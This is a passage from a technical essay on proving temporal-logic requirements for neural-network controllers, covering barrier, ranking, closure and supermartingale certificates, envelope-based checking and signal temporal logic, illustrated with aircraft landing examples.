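In the toy loop, crude interval bounds could not prove □(h ≤ 40) even for two steps. Now let the set be all heights from 0 to 40 metres, which includes every initial height. From a height of at most 10 metres, the next height is 0, and from a height between 10 and 40 metres, it is between 0 and 30. No step leaves the set, so the height never exceeds 40 metres.

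This check covers only one step, so errors can't build up, but it still has to be precise within that step. The crude interval calculation puts the next height between −40 and 70 metres when applied to the whole set at once. The proof above works because it splits the set at 10 metres, where the network changes from one linear rule to another.

Often the safe set itself is not an invariant. Let e be an aircraft's height above the glide path in metres, and r the change in e over the next step. The controller adjusts r so that

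e(t+1) = e(t) + r(t)

r(t+1) = −(e(t) + r(t))/2.

The aircraft starts within 10 metres of the glide path with r = 0, and should stay within 10 metres. The set |e| ≤ 10 is not an invariant because it contains the state e = 10, r = 5, from which the next deviation is 15 metres. No trajectory reaches that state, but the set includes it. Adding the condition |e + r| ≤ 10 excludes that state. The next e is then e + r, which is within 10 metres, and the next value of e + r is half the current one. The smaller set is therefore an invariant, and the requirement holds forever.

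Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Closure Certificates*, note that this kind of strengthening takes human ingenuity. Barrier certificates, which Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced, make it possible to automate the search. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

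The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. In the toy loop, B(h) = h − 40 is a barrier certificate for □(h ≤ 40).

The same function also works for the loop with the 10-metre updraft, where the aircraft never lands. Landing needs a different kind of proof.

### Proving "eventually" with a ranking function

A ranking function V assigns a number to each state. V has a lower bound, and it falls by at least a fixed amount ξ > 0 at every step until the system reaches its target. V can't fall forever, so the system reaches the target.

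In the toy loop, let V be the height h and let the target be h ≤ 0.1. Above 10 metres, V falls by 10 per step. Below that, it falls by h, which is more than 0.1 until the aircraft reaches the target. From 40 metres, V can fall by at least 0.1 no more than 400 times, so the aircraft lands within 400 steps. Setting V to h/10, rounded up to a whole number, gives a tighter bound. V then falls by 1 per step, so the aircraft lands within four steps. A ranking proof therefore produces a deadline, provided that V has an upper bound on the initial states, whereas a bounded check needs a deadline as input.

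The fixed amount matters because the height can fall at every step without ever reaching exactly 0. If a controller halves the height at every step, for example, the trajectory from 40 metres is 40, 20, 10, 5, and so on. In the updraft loop, no ranking function exists, because the state at 35 metres repeats and V(35) would have to be smaller than itself.

A similar argument proves ◇□. Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025), in *Control Closure Certificates*, give the conditions for showing that a system visits a set F only finitely often:

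V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ξ for every reachable state x in F

V(x′) ≤ V(x) for every other reachable state x.

For ◇□ground, F is the set of states in the air. Height does not work as V because it rises when the aircraft bounces. Total energy is a better candidate if the engines are idle and there is no wind. Drag removes at least a fixed amount of energy at every step in the air as long as the aircraft keeps a minimum speed, and nothing on the ground adds energy. Since the exact set of reachable states is usually unknown, the conditions have to hold on an inductive invariant.

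For □◇ground, V has to fall at every step in the air but may rise by any amount on the ground. Fuel behaves like this. An aircraft burns at least a certain amount per step in powered flight and can only refuel on the ground, so it can't fly forever. (The proof does not show that it comes down on a runway.)

Dividing the states in F into regions and finding a separate ranking function for each kind of step is unsound. Suppose a system alternates forever between states P and Q. One function can decrease on each step from P to Q, and another on each step from Q to P, yet the system never stops. The approach becomes sound if, for every pair of states one or more steps apart, at least one of the functions decreases from the earlier state to the later one. The example fails this condition because the system returns to P after two steps, and no function can decrease from a state to itself.

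### Closure certificates

A closure certificate, as Murali and colleagues define it in *Closure Certificates*, is a function T of two states. It must be at least 0 whenever the system can get from the first state to the second. Two conditions guarantee this for all states x and y and every possible next state x′ of x:

T(x, x′) ≥ 0

if T(x′, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

The first handles pairs that are one step apart. The second extends the result backwards by one step at a time, so by induction it covers pairs any number of steps apart. To prove safety, T also needs to satisfy

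T(x₀, u) ≤ −ξ

for every initial state x₀, every unsafe state u and some fixed ξ > 0. An unsafe state that is reachable from x₀ would need a value of T that is both at least 0 and negative. Because T describes pairs at least one step apart, a separate check has to rule out initial states that are already unsafe.

To prove that a system visits F only finitely often, T has to be bounded, and the safety condition gives way to this one, for all y and z in F:

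if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ.

Each new visit to F lowers T(x₀, ·) by at least ξ, but the value must stay at or above 0 because the visited states are reachable. So the trajectory can visit F only finitely many times.

A closure certificate for the toy loop illustrates the conditions. Heights are restricted to 0 to 40 metres, F is the set of heights above 0.1, and T(x, y) = y if y is at most the larger of x − 10 and 0, and T(x, y) = −1 otherwise. The first condition holds because the next height after x is the larger of x − 10 and 0. The second holds because the next height is never greater than the present one. The last holds because, if y and z are both above 0.1 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then z is at most y − 10, so T(x₀, z) is at least 10 lower than T(x₀, y). The certificate therefore proves ◇□(h ≤ 0.1). On the trajectory from 35 metres, for example, the values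 are T(35, 25) = 25, T(35, 15) = 15 and T(35, 5) = 5, after which the aircraft is on the ground.

### How automata extend this to all of LTL

Every LTL formula reduces to the property of visiting a set only finitely many times. The reduction uses a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states of its own that reads a trajectory step by step. The automaton accepts the trajectory if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For every LTL formula, there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories that satisfy the formula.

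To prove a formula φ, one builds the automaton for ¬φ and runs it alongside the closed-loop system. If no combined run visits an accepting state infinitely often, no trajectory satisfies ¬φ, so every trajectory satisfies φ.

The negation of □◇ground is ◇□air. Its automaton needs two states, *waiting* and *committed*. It starts in *waiting* and can stay there whatever the aircraft does. At any step when the aircraft is in the air, the automaton may move to *committed*, the accepting state. It then stays there until the aircraft lands, which ends the run. A run can therefore visit *committed* infinitely often only if, from some point on, the aircraft stays in the air forever.

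The closure certificate becomes a function T((x, q), (y, r)) of two combined states, where q and r are automaton states. The conditions stay the same, with the accepting states as F. In practice, Murali and colleagues use a separate expression for each pair of automaton states, so the two-state automaton needs four expressions. The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

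An older method uses barrier certificates to show that the system can't follow any path through the automaton to an accepting state. This is stricter than necessary. For ◇□ground, the automaton for the negation is in an accepting state whenever the aircraft has just been in the air. Every landing begins in the air, so the automaton reaches an accepting state even if the aircraft then lands and stays on the ground. Murali and colleagues prove that a closure certificate exists whenever the older method succeeds.

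### Random disturbances

Under the definition used so far, a system satisfies a formula only if every trajectory does. This can be too strict when disturbances are random. Suppose each approach ends in a landing with probability 1/2 and in a go-around otherwise, independently of earlier approaches. In one possible trajectory, the aircraft goes around forever. That trajectory has probability 0, but because it is possible, the system does not satisfy ◇ground.

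After k approaches, the aircraft is still in the air with probability (1/2)^k, which is positive for every k. Every version of the formula with a deadline therefore has a positive probability of failing, while the unbounded formula ◇ground is true with probability 1.

Supermartingale certificates prove such claims. They resemble ranking functions, except that only the expected value has to fall. In the example, each approach is one step, and W is 2 in the air and 0 on the ground. From the air, the expected next value is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, a drop of 1. If the aircraft stays down after landing, this proves that ◇□ground holds with probability 1.

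*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that covers all of LTL. It takes pairs of sets (A, B) and requires that any trajectory visiting A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. W must be at least 0. Its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount from states in A but not B, must not rise from states in neither set, and may change in any way from states in B. These conditions must hold on a set that the system stays in with probability 1. For □◇p, A contains all states and B is the set where p is true. For ◇□p, A is the set where p is false and B is empty. Longer formulas need an automaton and possibly several pairs.

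Their main result connects these certificates to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to collect rewards. Training often involves estimating a value function, the expected total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards and the controller meet certain conditions, a constant minus this value function is a valid certificate.

The go-around example shows why. Each step on the ground earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The value on the ground is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and the value in the air is about 8.18. Subtracting each value from 10 gives W, which is 0 on the ground and about 1.82 in the air. From the air, W is expected to halve at the next step, a drop of about 0.91.

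Abate and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid in which a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight LTL formulas, they compared a controller that satisfies the formula with probability 1 with one that does not. The certificates passed for all eight good controllers and failed for all eight bad ones, including one that succeeded with probability 0.83. However, the grid is finite and its probabilities are known, so they could calculate the value functions exactly. The theorems also cover continuous states, but there they would have to approximate the value function, for example with another neural network, and they leave such experiments to future work.

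### Finding a certificate

The standard objection to certificates is that they are hard to find. Most methods fix a template, such as all polynomials of degree 4, and search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. If the search fails, the requirement may be false, or the template may be too small. Samari, Abate and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that failing to find a barrier certificate proves nothing about safety. No method can succeed for every system, because the general problem is undecidable.

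Murali and colleagues describe two ways to search for certificates. The first solves for coefficients that work at a sample of states, looks for a state where the resulting function breaks a condition, adds that state to the sample and repeats. This process may never finish. The second requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which guarantees that they are never negative. It can miss valid certificates because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Closure certificates also make the search larger because they involve two states at once. For three state variables and a polynomial of degree 4, the paper's formulas for the size of the sum-of-squares problem give 100 for a barrier certificate and 784 for a closure certificate.

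A closure certificate can be much simpler than a barrier certificate. Suppose a system starts at 1, 3 or 5, jumps to 0 in one step and stays there. The unsafe states are 2 and 4. A barrier certificate must be at most 0 at 1, 3 and 5 and positive at 2 and 4, so it changes sign four times, which no quadratic can do. The linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate, because it is 0 when y is 0, the only possible next state, and at most −2 when y is unsafe. Murali and colleagues give similar examples that rule out barrier certificates of any fixed degree.

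Another response is to combine several functions. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses functions T₀, T₁, …, T_k, where T₀ covers pairs one step apart, T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, and so on. Only the last has to cover all longer distances. The survey by Samari and colleagues describes a similar relaxation for barrier certificates, which may rise by a limited amount on up to k − 1 steps as long as there is no net rise over k steps.

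The published closure certificates cover small systems:

| System | State variables | Requirement | Certificate | Search time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillator (Murali and colleagues) | 1 | Phase never between 140° and 160° | One linear function | About 10 minutes |
| Two coupled oscillators (same paper) | 2 | Neither phase ever between 150° and 160° | One function in linear pieces | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
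| Two heated rooms (same paper) | 2 | Eventually both rooms stay above 26 °C | One function in pieces with squared terms | About 1.5 hours |
| System with a set to visit only finitely often (Oumer and colleagues) | 3 | Finitely many visits | Three functions of degree 4 | 133 seconds |
| Two cooled rooms (same paper) | 2 | a U □c, where a and c are temperature ranges | Three functions in pieces of degree 3 | 33 seconds |

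For the last two systems, Oumer and colleagues found no single certificate up to degrees 5 and 6, respectively. None of the oscillators or rooms has a neural network in its loop. The heated rooms have a controller, but it is a linear formula.

Two of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Murali and colleagues report that the single oscillator has a linear closure certificate but no linear barrier certificate. But B(x) = x − 2.3, with the phase x in radians, meets their own definition of a barrier certificate. The initial phases are at most 1.75, the unsafe ones start at 2.44, and the largest phase that any state can lead to is about 2.16. They probably required instead that B never increase, a stricter condition that fails because a phase of 1 leads to 2.16.

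The cooled rooms have a short proof that needs no search. With the constants filled in, the temperatures x₁ and x₂ follow

x₁(t+1) = 0.01 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.667 x₁(t) + 0.01 x₂(t).

The range c covers x₁ from 0 to 10 and x₂ from 0 to 8. From anywhere in c, the next temperatures are at most 4.1 and 6.8, so c is an inductive invariant. The initial temperatures are at most 12 and 10, and after one step they are at most 5.2 and 8.2. After two steps both are below 5, so the system is in c and stays there. At any earlier step outside c, x₂ is between 8 and 10, which is within the range a (x₂ from 7 to 10). This proves a U □c. The proof needed only a short bounded calculation and an invariant, although no single polynomial certificate was found.

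If the controller is not yet fixed, we can search for it and a certificate together, as Murali and colleagues do in *Control Closure Certificates*. Their conditions cover both finitely and infinitely many visits to a set and allow separate ranking functions for separate regions.

### Checking a network against a proven envelope

Teuber and colleagues avoid searching for a new certificate for each network. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule specifying which commands are allowed in each state. A proof shows that the system is safe forever if the controller always picks an allowed command, and a separate check then shows that the network always does.

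In the toy loop, an envelope could allow any descent between 0 and h metres from height h. Every controller that stays within this envelope keeps the height between 0 and 40 metres forever. We then only need to check that the network stays within it, and it does, because 0 ≤ NN(h) ≤ h for every h from 0 to 40. The proof that the envelope is safe depends on the physics, so a change in the physics requires a new proof. With the 10-metre updraft, for example, the envelope is no longer safe, because a controller could command a descent of 0 at 40 metres and the aircraft would rise to 50.

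Teuber and colleagues' main example is a car approaching a second car that drives ahead of it at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows zero acceleration, or any other acceleration within the car's limits, only under certain conditions on the gap and the closing speed. The proof covers any number of control decisions and every moment between them. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations.

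The method then proceeds as follows:

1. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks that the envelope is safe forever. The proof includes an inductive invariant.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true of a state and a command if the envelope allows that command in that state.
3. A network verifier searches for a state in the invariant for which the network outputs a forbidden command.
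4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the system with the network is safe forever.

The third step is difficult because the formulas are usually nonlinear, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For instance, a car that closes in at speed v and can brake at rate B needs a gap of v²/(2B) to avoid a crash. Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic, which splits a nonlinear question into linear ones and uses exact arithmetic where the linear approximations may have produced a false alarm. Mosaic is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, and conditions written as polynomials.

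They applied the method to cruise control, steering under uncertainty and vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. In the collision avoidance benchmark, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and, in the unsafe ones, listed every region with counterexamples. The guarantee depends on an envelope that somebody has already proved, and control theorists had published one for collision avoidance.

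*Vancomycert* shows what to do when no envelope is available. Sirman and colleagues study vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. Every 12 hours, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons sets a dose based on drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

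After a single dose, the concentration in their model rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is proportional to the dose. If K is the peak per unit of dose for a given patient, c the current concentration and f(c) the network's dose, it is enough that

c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when the patient receives a new one. The total therefore never exceeds c plus the new peak. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step. The inequality is linear in the dose, so a standard network verifier, Marabou, could check it for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kg.

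The proof has some weaknesses. The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's result, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the conclusion, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. Marabou also could not handle the exact inequality, so they checked a version that treats very small doses as zero. Finally, the theorem's total concentration includes only the doses the network has given. It omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the first dose. Including it should not break the proof, because that initial amount only declines.

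*Vancomycert* and VerSAILLE prove only "always" requirements. A cruise control that always brakes stays inside Teuber and colleagues' envelope, and a controller that never gives the drug satisfies the inequality for vancomycin. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections. Proving that the patient eventually recovers would also require a ranking argument, with a quantity that falls as the infection clears.

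## The case for time-bounded formulas

An aircraft with 30 minutes of fuel left has to land within 30 minutes. The formula ◇ground does not include this limit, so it is true of a modelled aircraft that lands after two hours. People who favour time-bounded formulas say that such an aircraft has failed, so the requirement should include the deadline. With steps of 0.1 seconds, 30 minutes is 18,000 steps, and they would write ◇≤18000 ground.

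If the model tracks fuel, LTL can exclude the late landing without an explicit deadline. The formula (fuel > 0) U ground is false for any aircraft that runs out of fuel before it lands. But if the engines burn fuel at a steady rate, the remaining fuel determines the remaining flight time, so the formula still sets a deadline, expressed in fuel instead of time. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model has no fuel variable, so the deadline has to be explicit there.

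### Deadlines as safety properties

Adding a clock to the state turns the safety property ◇≤k p into an "always" requirement. In the toy loop from the first section, let c start at 0 and grow by 1 at every step on which the aircraft is still above the ground. Then ◇≤4 (h ≤ 0) means the same as □(c ≤ 4), which can be proved with an inductive invariant such as the set of states with 0 ≤ h ≤ 40 − 10c. This set contains every initial state, since c starts at 0 and h starts at 40 or less. Each step above the ground raises c by 1 and lowers h by 10 metres, or to 0 if less than that remains, so no step leaves the set. Because h can't be negative, c never exceeds 4.

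The blog post *formal methods for doing what* (2007) describes the same conversion for operating systems. "Every process eventually makes progress" becomes the requirement that the system never reaches a state in which a process has waited longer than t nanoseconds.

In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety", and explained this by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Suppose the steps of a model last 20 seconds, then 10, then 5, and so on, so that the total never reaches 40 seconds. An aircraft that stays in the air throughout never meets a 45-second deadline for landing, but no finite part of its trajectory shows a violation, because 45 seconds never pass. This can't happen if time eventually passes every limit, as it does with steps of fixed length.

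Passengers need the aircraft to land by a deadline, which is a better argument for time-bounded formulas than the claim that unbounded requirements are meaningless. According to Leslie Lamport's note on *EWD 1013*, Edsger Dijkstra rejected fairness, which requires, for example, that every waiting process eventually gets its turn, as meaningless because nobody can verify it by watching a system for a finite time. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless, since no finite observation can refute the claim that a program will stop. No finite observation can refute "the aircraft eventually lands" either, yet that requirement is plainly meaningful.

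### Faults that appear early

A bounded check is also useful for finding faults, provided they appear early. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on this, citing experience with bounded model checking, which searches all trajectories up to a fixed horizon and often finds bugs after only a few steps. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues) notes that closed-loop tools typically check only bounded specifications because the unbounded problem is often undecidable.

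Akintunde and colleagues use VerticalCAS as their test case, a set of nine neural networks that advise a pilot once per second to climb, descend or hold. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, for k from 1 to 6, whichever of three permitted accelerations the pilot chooses at each step.

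With an initial sink rate of 22.5 feet per second, the search found a violation at the third step. The networks advised a climb every time and the pilot pulled up at a quarter of g, but the aircraft still came within 97.7 feet of the intruder. By the paper's equations, it was 100.1 feet above the intruder one second earlier and would be 103.4 feet above it one second later if the pilot kept pulling up. A check of step 4 alone would miss this violation.

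The example is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The paper defines a near mid-air collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. At the third step, the aircraft still have 22 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, which the formula ignores. The fault also appears early partly because the search starts its trajectories close to the intruder, whereas Bak and Tran's collisions began with the aircraft much too far apart to collide within six seconds.

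### Four languages with deadlines

Several languages attach deadlines to temporal operators, and they differ in how they measure time and in what they say about a single state:

| Language | Time | Conditions on a state | Deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded LTL, as used in statistical model checking | Time elapsed along a simulated trajectory | True or false | On every temporal operator |
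| Mission-time LTL | Whole steps | True or false | On every temporal operator, as an interval |
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | Usually real time | True or false | Optional, as an interval |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Real time | Inequalities on real-valued signals | Optional, as an interval |

Statistical model checking runs many random simulations, evaluates the formula on each, and estimates the probability that it is true. The formula's deadlines guarantee that every simulation can stop. The method suits requirements such as EASA's limit of about one in a million on the probability of landing too far along the runway. Being 95 per cent confident that a system meets that limit requires about three million independent simulated landings without a failure.

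Mission-time LTL came out of work on monitoring unmanned aircraft in flight. A formula such as ◇[100,600] ground requires the aircraft to be on the ground at some step from 100 to 600. MTL allows the same intervals in real time and also allows temporal operators without a deadline. It can require one event to occur exactly five seconds after another.

The languages do not all define "until" the same way. In MTL, air U[100,600] ground requires the aircraft to be in the air from step 0 until it lands. The usual definition of mission-time LTL requires this only from step 100 onwards, so an aircraft that bounces off the runway at step 50 and lands at step 300 satisfies the formula in mission-time LTL but violates it in MTL.

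### Signal temporal logic

STL extends MTL to measured quantities. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use this grammar, written here with the symbols from earlier sections:

φ ::= μ(x) ≥ 0 | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ◇[a,b] φ | □[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] φ | φ R[a,b] φ

Here μ is a linear function of the state, so "height at most 0.1 metres" becomes 0.1 − h ≥ 0. R is "release", the counterpart of U from the first section. The grammar also allows <, ≤ and > in place of ≥. It doesn't need ¬, because you can always move a negation inwards until it only reverses an inequality.

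Every interval in this version is finite, but STL in general is not limited to finite intervals. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) allows the upper bound b to be infinite, which brings back the unbounded operators.

### The robustness score

Where LTL gives only a verdict of true or false, STL can also grade a trajectory with a robustness score, written ρ(φ, t) for formula φ at time t:

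- For μ(x) ≥ 0, the score is μ(x(t)).
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two scores, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For □[a,b] φ, it is the smallest score of φ between t+a and t+b.
- For ◇[a,b] φ, it is the largest score of φ between t+a and t+b.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, every arrival time t′ between t+a and t+b gets the smaller of two numbers: the score of ψ at t′, and the lowest score of φ from t until just before t′. The result is the largest of these values.

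The formula is true if the score is positive and false if it is negative. A score of exactly 0 does not determine whether the formula is true.

Take the requirement "touch down within 45 seconds with a sink rate of at most 3 m/s". With w for the sink rate, one version is

◇[0,45] (h ≤ 0.1) ∧ □[0,45] (w ≤ 3).

The sink limit applies throughout, which avoids having to single out the moment of touchdown. Here is a landing, with samples only every 15 seconds to keep the table short:

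| Time (s) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height h (m) | 48 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Sink rate w (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 − h | −47.9 | −28.9 | −7.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 − w | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The "eventually" part scores 0.1, the largest value in its row, and the "always" part scores 1.4, the smallest value in its row. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the aircraft meets the requirement. If the deadline were 30 seconds instead of 45, the score would be −7.9, because the aircraft is still 7.9 metres too high at 30 seconds. If the sink rate had been 4 m/s at 15 seconds, the score would have been −1.

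The score depends on the units because it compares metres with metres per second. If height is measured in centimetres, the height margin is 10 instead of 0.1, and the score of the same landing rises to 1.4. Changing units never changes the score's sign. The score also doesn't measure how early the aircraft lands. An aircraft can't sink below the runway, so the "eventually" part can't exceed 0.1, whether touchdown comes after 15 seconds or 44.

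Whether air U[0,600] ground can be true depends on how "until" is defined. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) requires the left side to hold up to and including the arrival time. Under that definition, the formula is false for every trajectory, because the aircraft would have to be in the air and on the ground at once. The definition above, from Hashemi and colleagues, avoids this problem because it requires the left side to hold only before the arrival time.

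### Turning a formula into a neural network

In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues described the verification of STL requirements for neural controllers as largely unexplored. Their idea was to turn the formula itself into a neural network. The robustness score uses only minimum and maximum once the values μ(x) are known, and four ReLU neurons can compute a minimum:

min(x, y) = ½ (ReLU(x+y) − ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(y−x)).

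For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives ½ (8 − 0 − 0 − 2) = 3. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum. To find the minimum over many time steps, the method compares the values in pairs, then compares the smaller values in pairs, and so on until one remains. A formula over 400 steps needs nine rounds of comparison. The formula fixes all of this network's weights, so it needs no training.

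A second network computes the trajectory from the initial state by applying the controller and the physics once per step, and it passes all the states to the formula network. The combined network maps an initial state to one number, the robustness score. If a network verifier proves that this score is positive for every initial state in the set, the closed-loop system satisfies the formula.

The exact version of this requires the physics to be linear or itself a ReLU network. In most of their experiments, Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the physics, in three cases on a million or more simulated steps, and the proofs apply to that imitation. In one example, the system must reach a target region between steps 75 and 100 and avoid two other regions. The exact calculation put the score between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves the formula for the imitated physics,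 but an accumulated error of about that size over 100 steps could cancel the margin. A faster over-approximation put the score between −0.0319 and 0.0256, a range that includes zero, so it could neither prove nor disprove the formula.

Another example is a car that follows a braking car. Whenever the gap falls below 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed, it must exceed 12 + 1.4v metres within three steps (0.3 seconds). The lowest score over all initial states was 15.9. If the gap ever fell below the first limit, that score would require it to be 15.9 metres above the second limit 0.3 seconds later, and no ordinary car can brake hard enough for that. So the gap practically never falls below the first limit, which means that the formula is vacuously true in the sense of Barnat and colleagues and the three-step deadline was never tested.

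For networks with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use a bound L on how fast the score can change between initial states. They divide the initial set into cells and compute the score at each cell's corners. If the lowest corner score is greater than L times the cell's diameter, the score is positive everywhere in the cell. Otherwise, they split the cell.

In the toy loop, take ◇≤3 (h ≤ 12) and an initial height h₀ between 30 and 40 metres. The score is 42 − h₀, so L = 1. The lowest corner score for the whole range is 2, which is too low for a width of 10. The half from 30 to 35 passes, with a lowest score of 7 and a width of 5. The other half must be split again. The cell from 35 to 37.5 then passes, and the one from 37.5 to 40 passes after one more split. Checking these four cells proves the formula for every initial height in the range. Hashemi and colleagues could not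 get conclusive results this way for arbitrary nonlinear physics because their values of L were too large.

Researchers have since also used the robustness score to build controllers. Serizawa and colleagues train recurrent networks to maximise the average score minus a penalty for control effort. They noticed that the best route around an obstacle can change abruptly with the starting angle. In their example, vehicles that start at 0 and 30 degrees pass the obstacle on the right, but one that starts at 60 degrees passes it on the left. They therefore group similar routes and train a separate network for each group. The controllers can still fail from individual initial states, so a high average score does not prove them correct.

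Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, compute the initial states from which some control can satisfy an STL formula. They point out that an aircraft may have time to reach either of two waypoints before a deadline but not both, so ◇[0,T] A and ◇[0,T] B can each be achievable when their conjunction is not. Their method therefore considers every order of visits. It determines whether the mission is feasible without disturbances, but not whether a given network will fly it. The method approximates the set of feasible states with a neural network, whose training penalises errors on the unsafe side but does not rule them out.

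### Steps and seconds

A deadline of 40 seconds is 400 steps if the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, and 4,000 steps if it runs every 0.01 seconds. The formula ◇≤400 ground, which requires the aircraft to reach the ground within 400 steps, allows 40 seconds at the slower rate but only 4 at the faster one. Engineers who speed up a controller therefore have to rewrite every formula that counts steps, but can keep those written in seconds.

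Many papers on neural controllers, including those by Hashemi and colleagues and Serizawa and colleagues, use the name STL but measure time in steps. Their horizons can be short when converted to seconds. In the quadrotor example of Hashemi and colleagues, the quadrotor must reach one of two regions within 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each, so the proof covers one second of flight.

Like Bak and Tran's collision check, the robustness score misses what happens between samples. In the landing above, the aircraft touches down sometime between the samples at 30 and 45 seconds, which have sink rates of 1.2 and 0 m/s. It could have hit the runway at 5 m/s, and the score would still be 0.1.

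A safety margin can close this gap if the signal can't change too fast. Suppose the sink rate in the air rises by at most 2 m/s per second. With samples every 0.1 seconds, the sink rate is never more than 0.2 m/s above the latest sample, so a limit of 2.8 m/s at the samples guarantees 3 m/s throughout, including at touchdown. With samples every 15 seconds, the margin would be 30 m/s, which is unusable because it exceeds the 3 m/s limit itself. Hashemi and colleagues mention that standard error analysis can cover the time between samples, but they leave it out of their method.

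Sampling more often makes the margin smaller but adds steps, and each step of an over-approximation can add error. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this on an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by camera. One network stands in for the camera by generating images from the aircraft's position and heading, and another estimates position and heading from those images. The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and calculated from which of them the aircraft provably stays on the runway:

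| Controller runs | Cells proved safe |
| --- | --- |
| Once per second | 90% |
| 2 times per second | 89% |
| 10 times per second | 76% |
| 100 times per second | 0% |
| Continuously (new method) | 84% |

Faster control usually improves an aircraft's steering, so the 0 per cent comes from error that accumulates in the analysis, not from a dangerous controller.

The new method treats the controller as acting continuously. For each cell, it simulates short trajectories, draws a box around them with some margin, and fits a linear formula to the network's steering commands within the box. It adds an error band to cover the difference between the formula and the network. A standard tool for differential equations then computes every state the aircraft can pass through at any moment during the next time step. If any of these states lies outside the box, the method enlarges the box and starts again.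 It then links each cell to the cells that can follow it and searches backwards from the unsafe ones. Because the search continues until it finds no new cells, the result is not limited to a fixed period of time.

The 84 per cent figure is not yet proven, because the error bands come from sampled data. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two network verifiers to check whether the bands contain the network's true output, but the tools returned no result for about 80 per cent of the cells. The tools confirmed most of the remaining bands but found a few that were about 5 per cent too narrow. Widening all the bands by 10 per cent reduced the safe share to 83 per cent, but most of the bands are still unconfirmed. The researchers also acknowledge that real controllers run neither continuously nor at perfectly regular intervals.

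### Arbitrary deadlines and what comes after them

Defenders of full LTL object that a deadline is often arbitrary, and an experiment by Hashemi and colleagues shows that a small change to a deadline can change the result. A simple system had to visit four regions in order, each within a set time after the previous one. With 8 to 9 steps allowed for the last leg, the formula was true from every initial state, with a lowest score of 0.1032. With 9 to 10 steps allowed for the same system, some initial states violated the formula, and the lowest score was −0.3271.

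Good deadlines come from real-world constraints, such as the fuel available for landing or the runway available for stopping. A designer who doesn't know the right number yet can leave it open. The requirement in *formal methods for doing what* has a limit of t nanoseconds "for some t that we do not specify now", and the verifier can look for the smallest value that works. The same post nevertheless calls "every process eventually makes progress" a "perfectly sensible abstraction". A designer may want to state that progress is required before anyone has chosen a processor or can estimate t.

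The other objection is that a bounded formula imposes nothing after its horizon. An aircraft that touches down gently at 40 seconds and takes off again at 46 satisfies the STL formula above. One remedy is to repeat the deadline forever. The specification pattern *Bounded Response* has the form

□(φ → ◇≤τ ψ),

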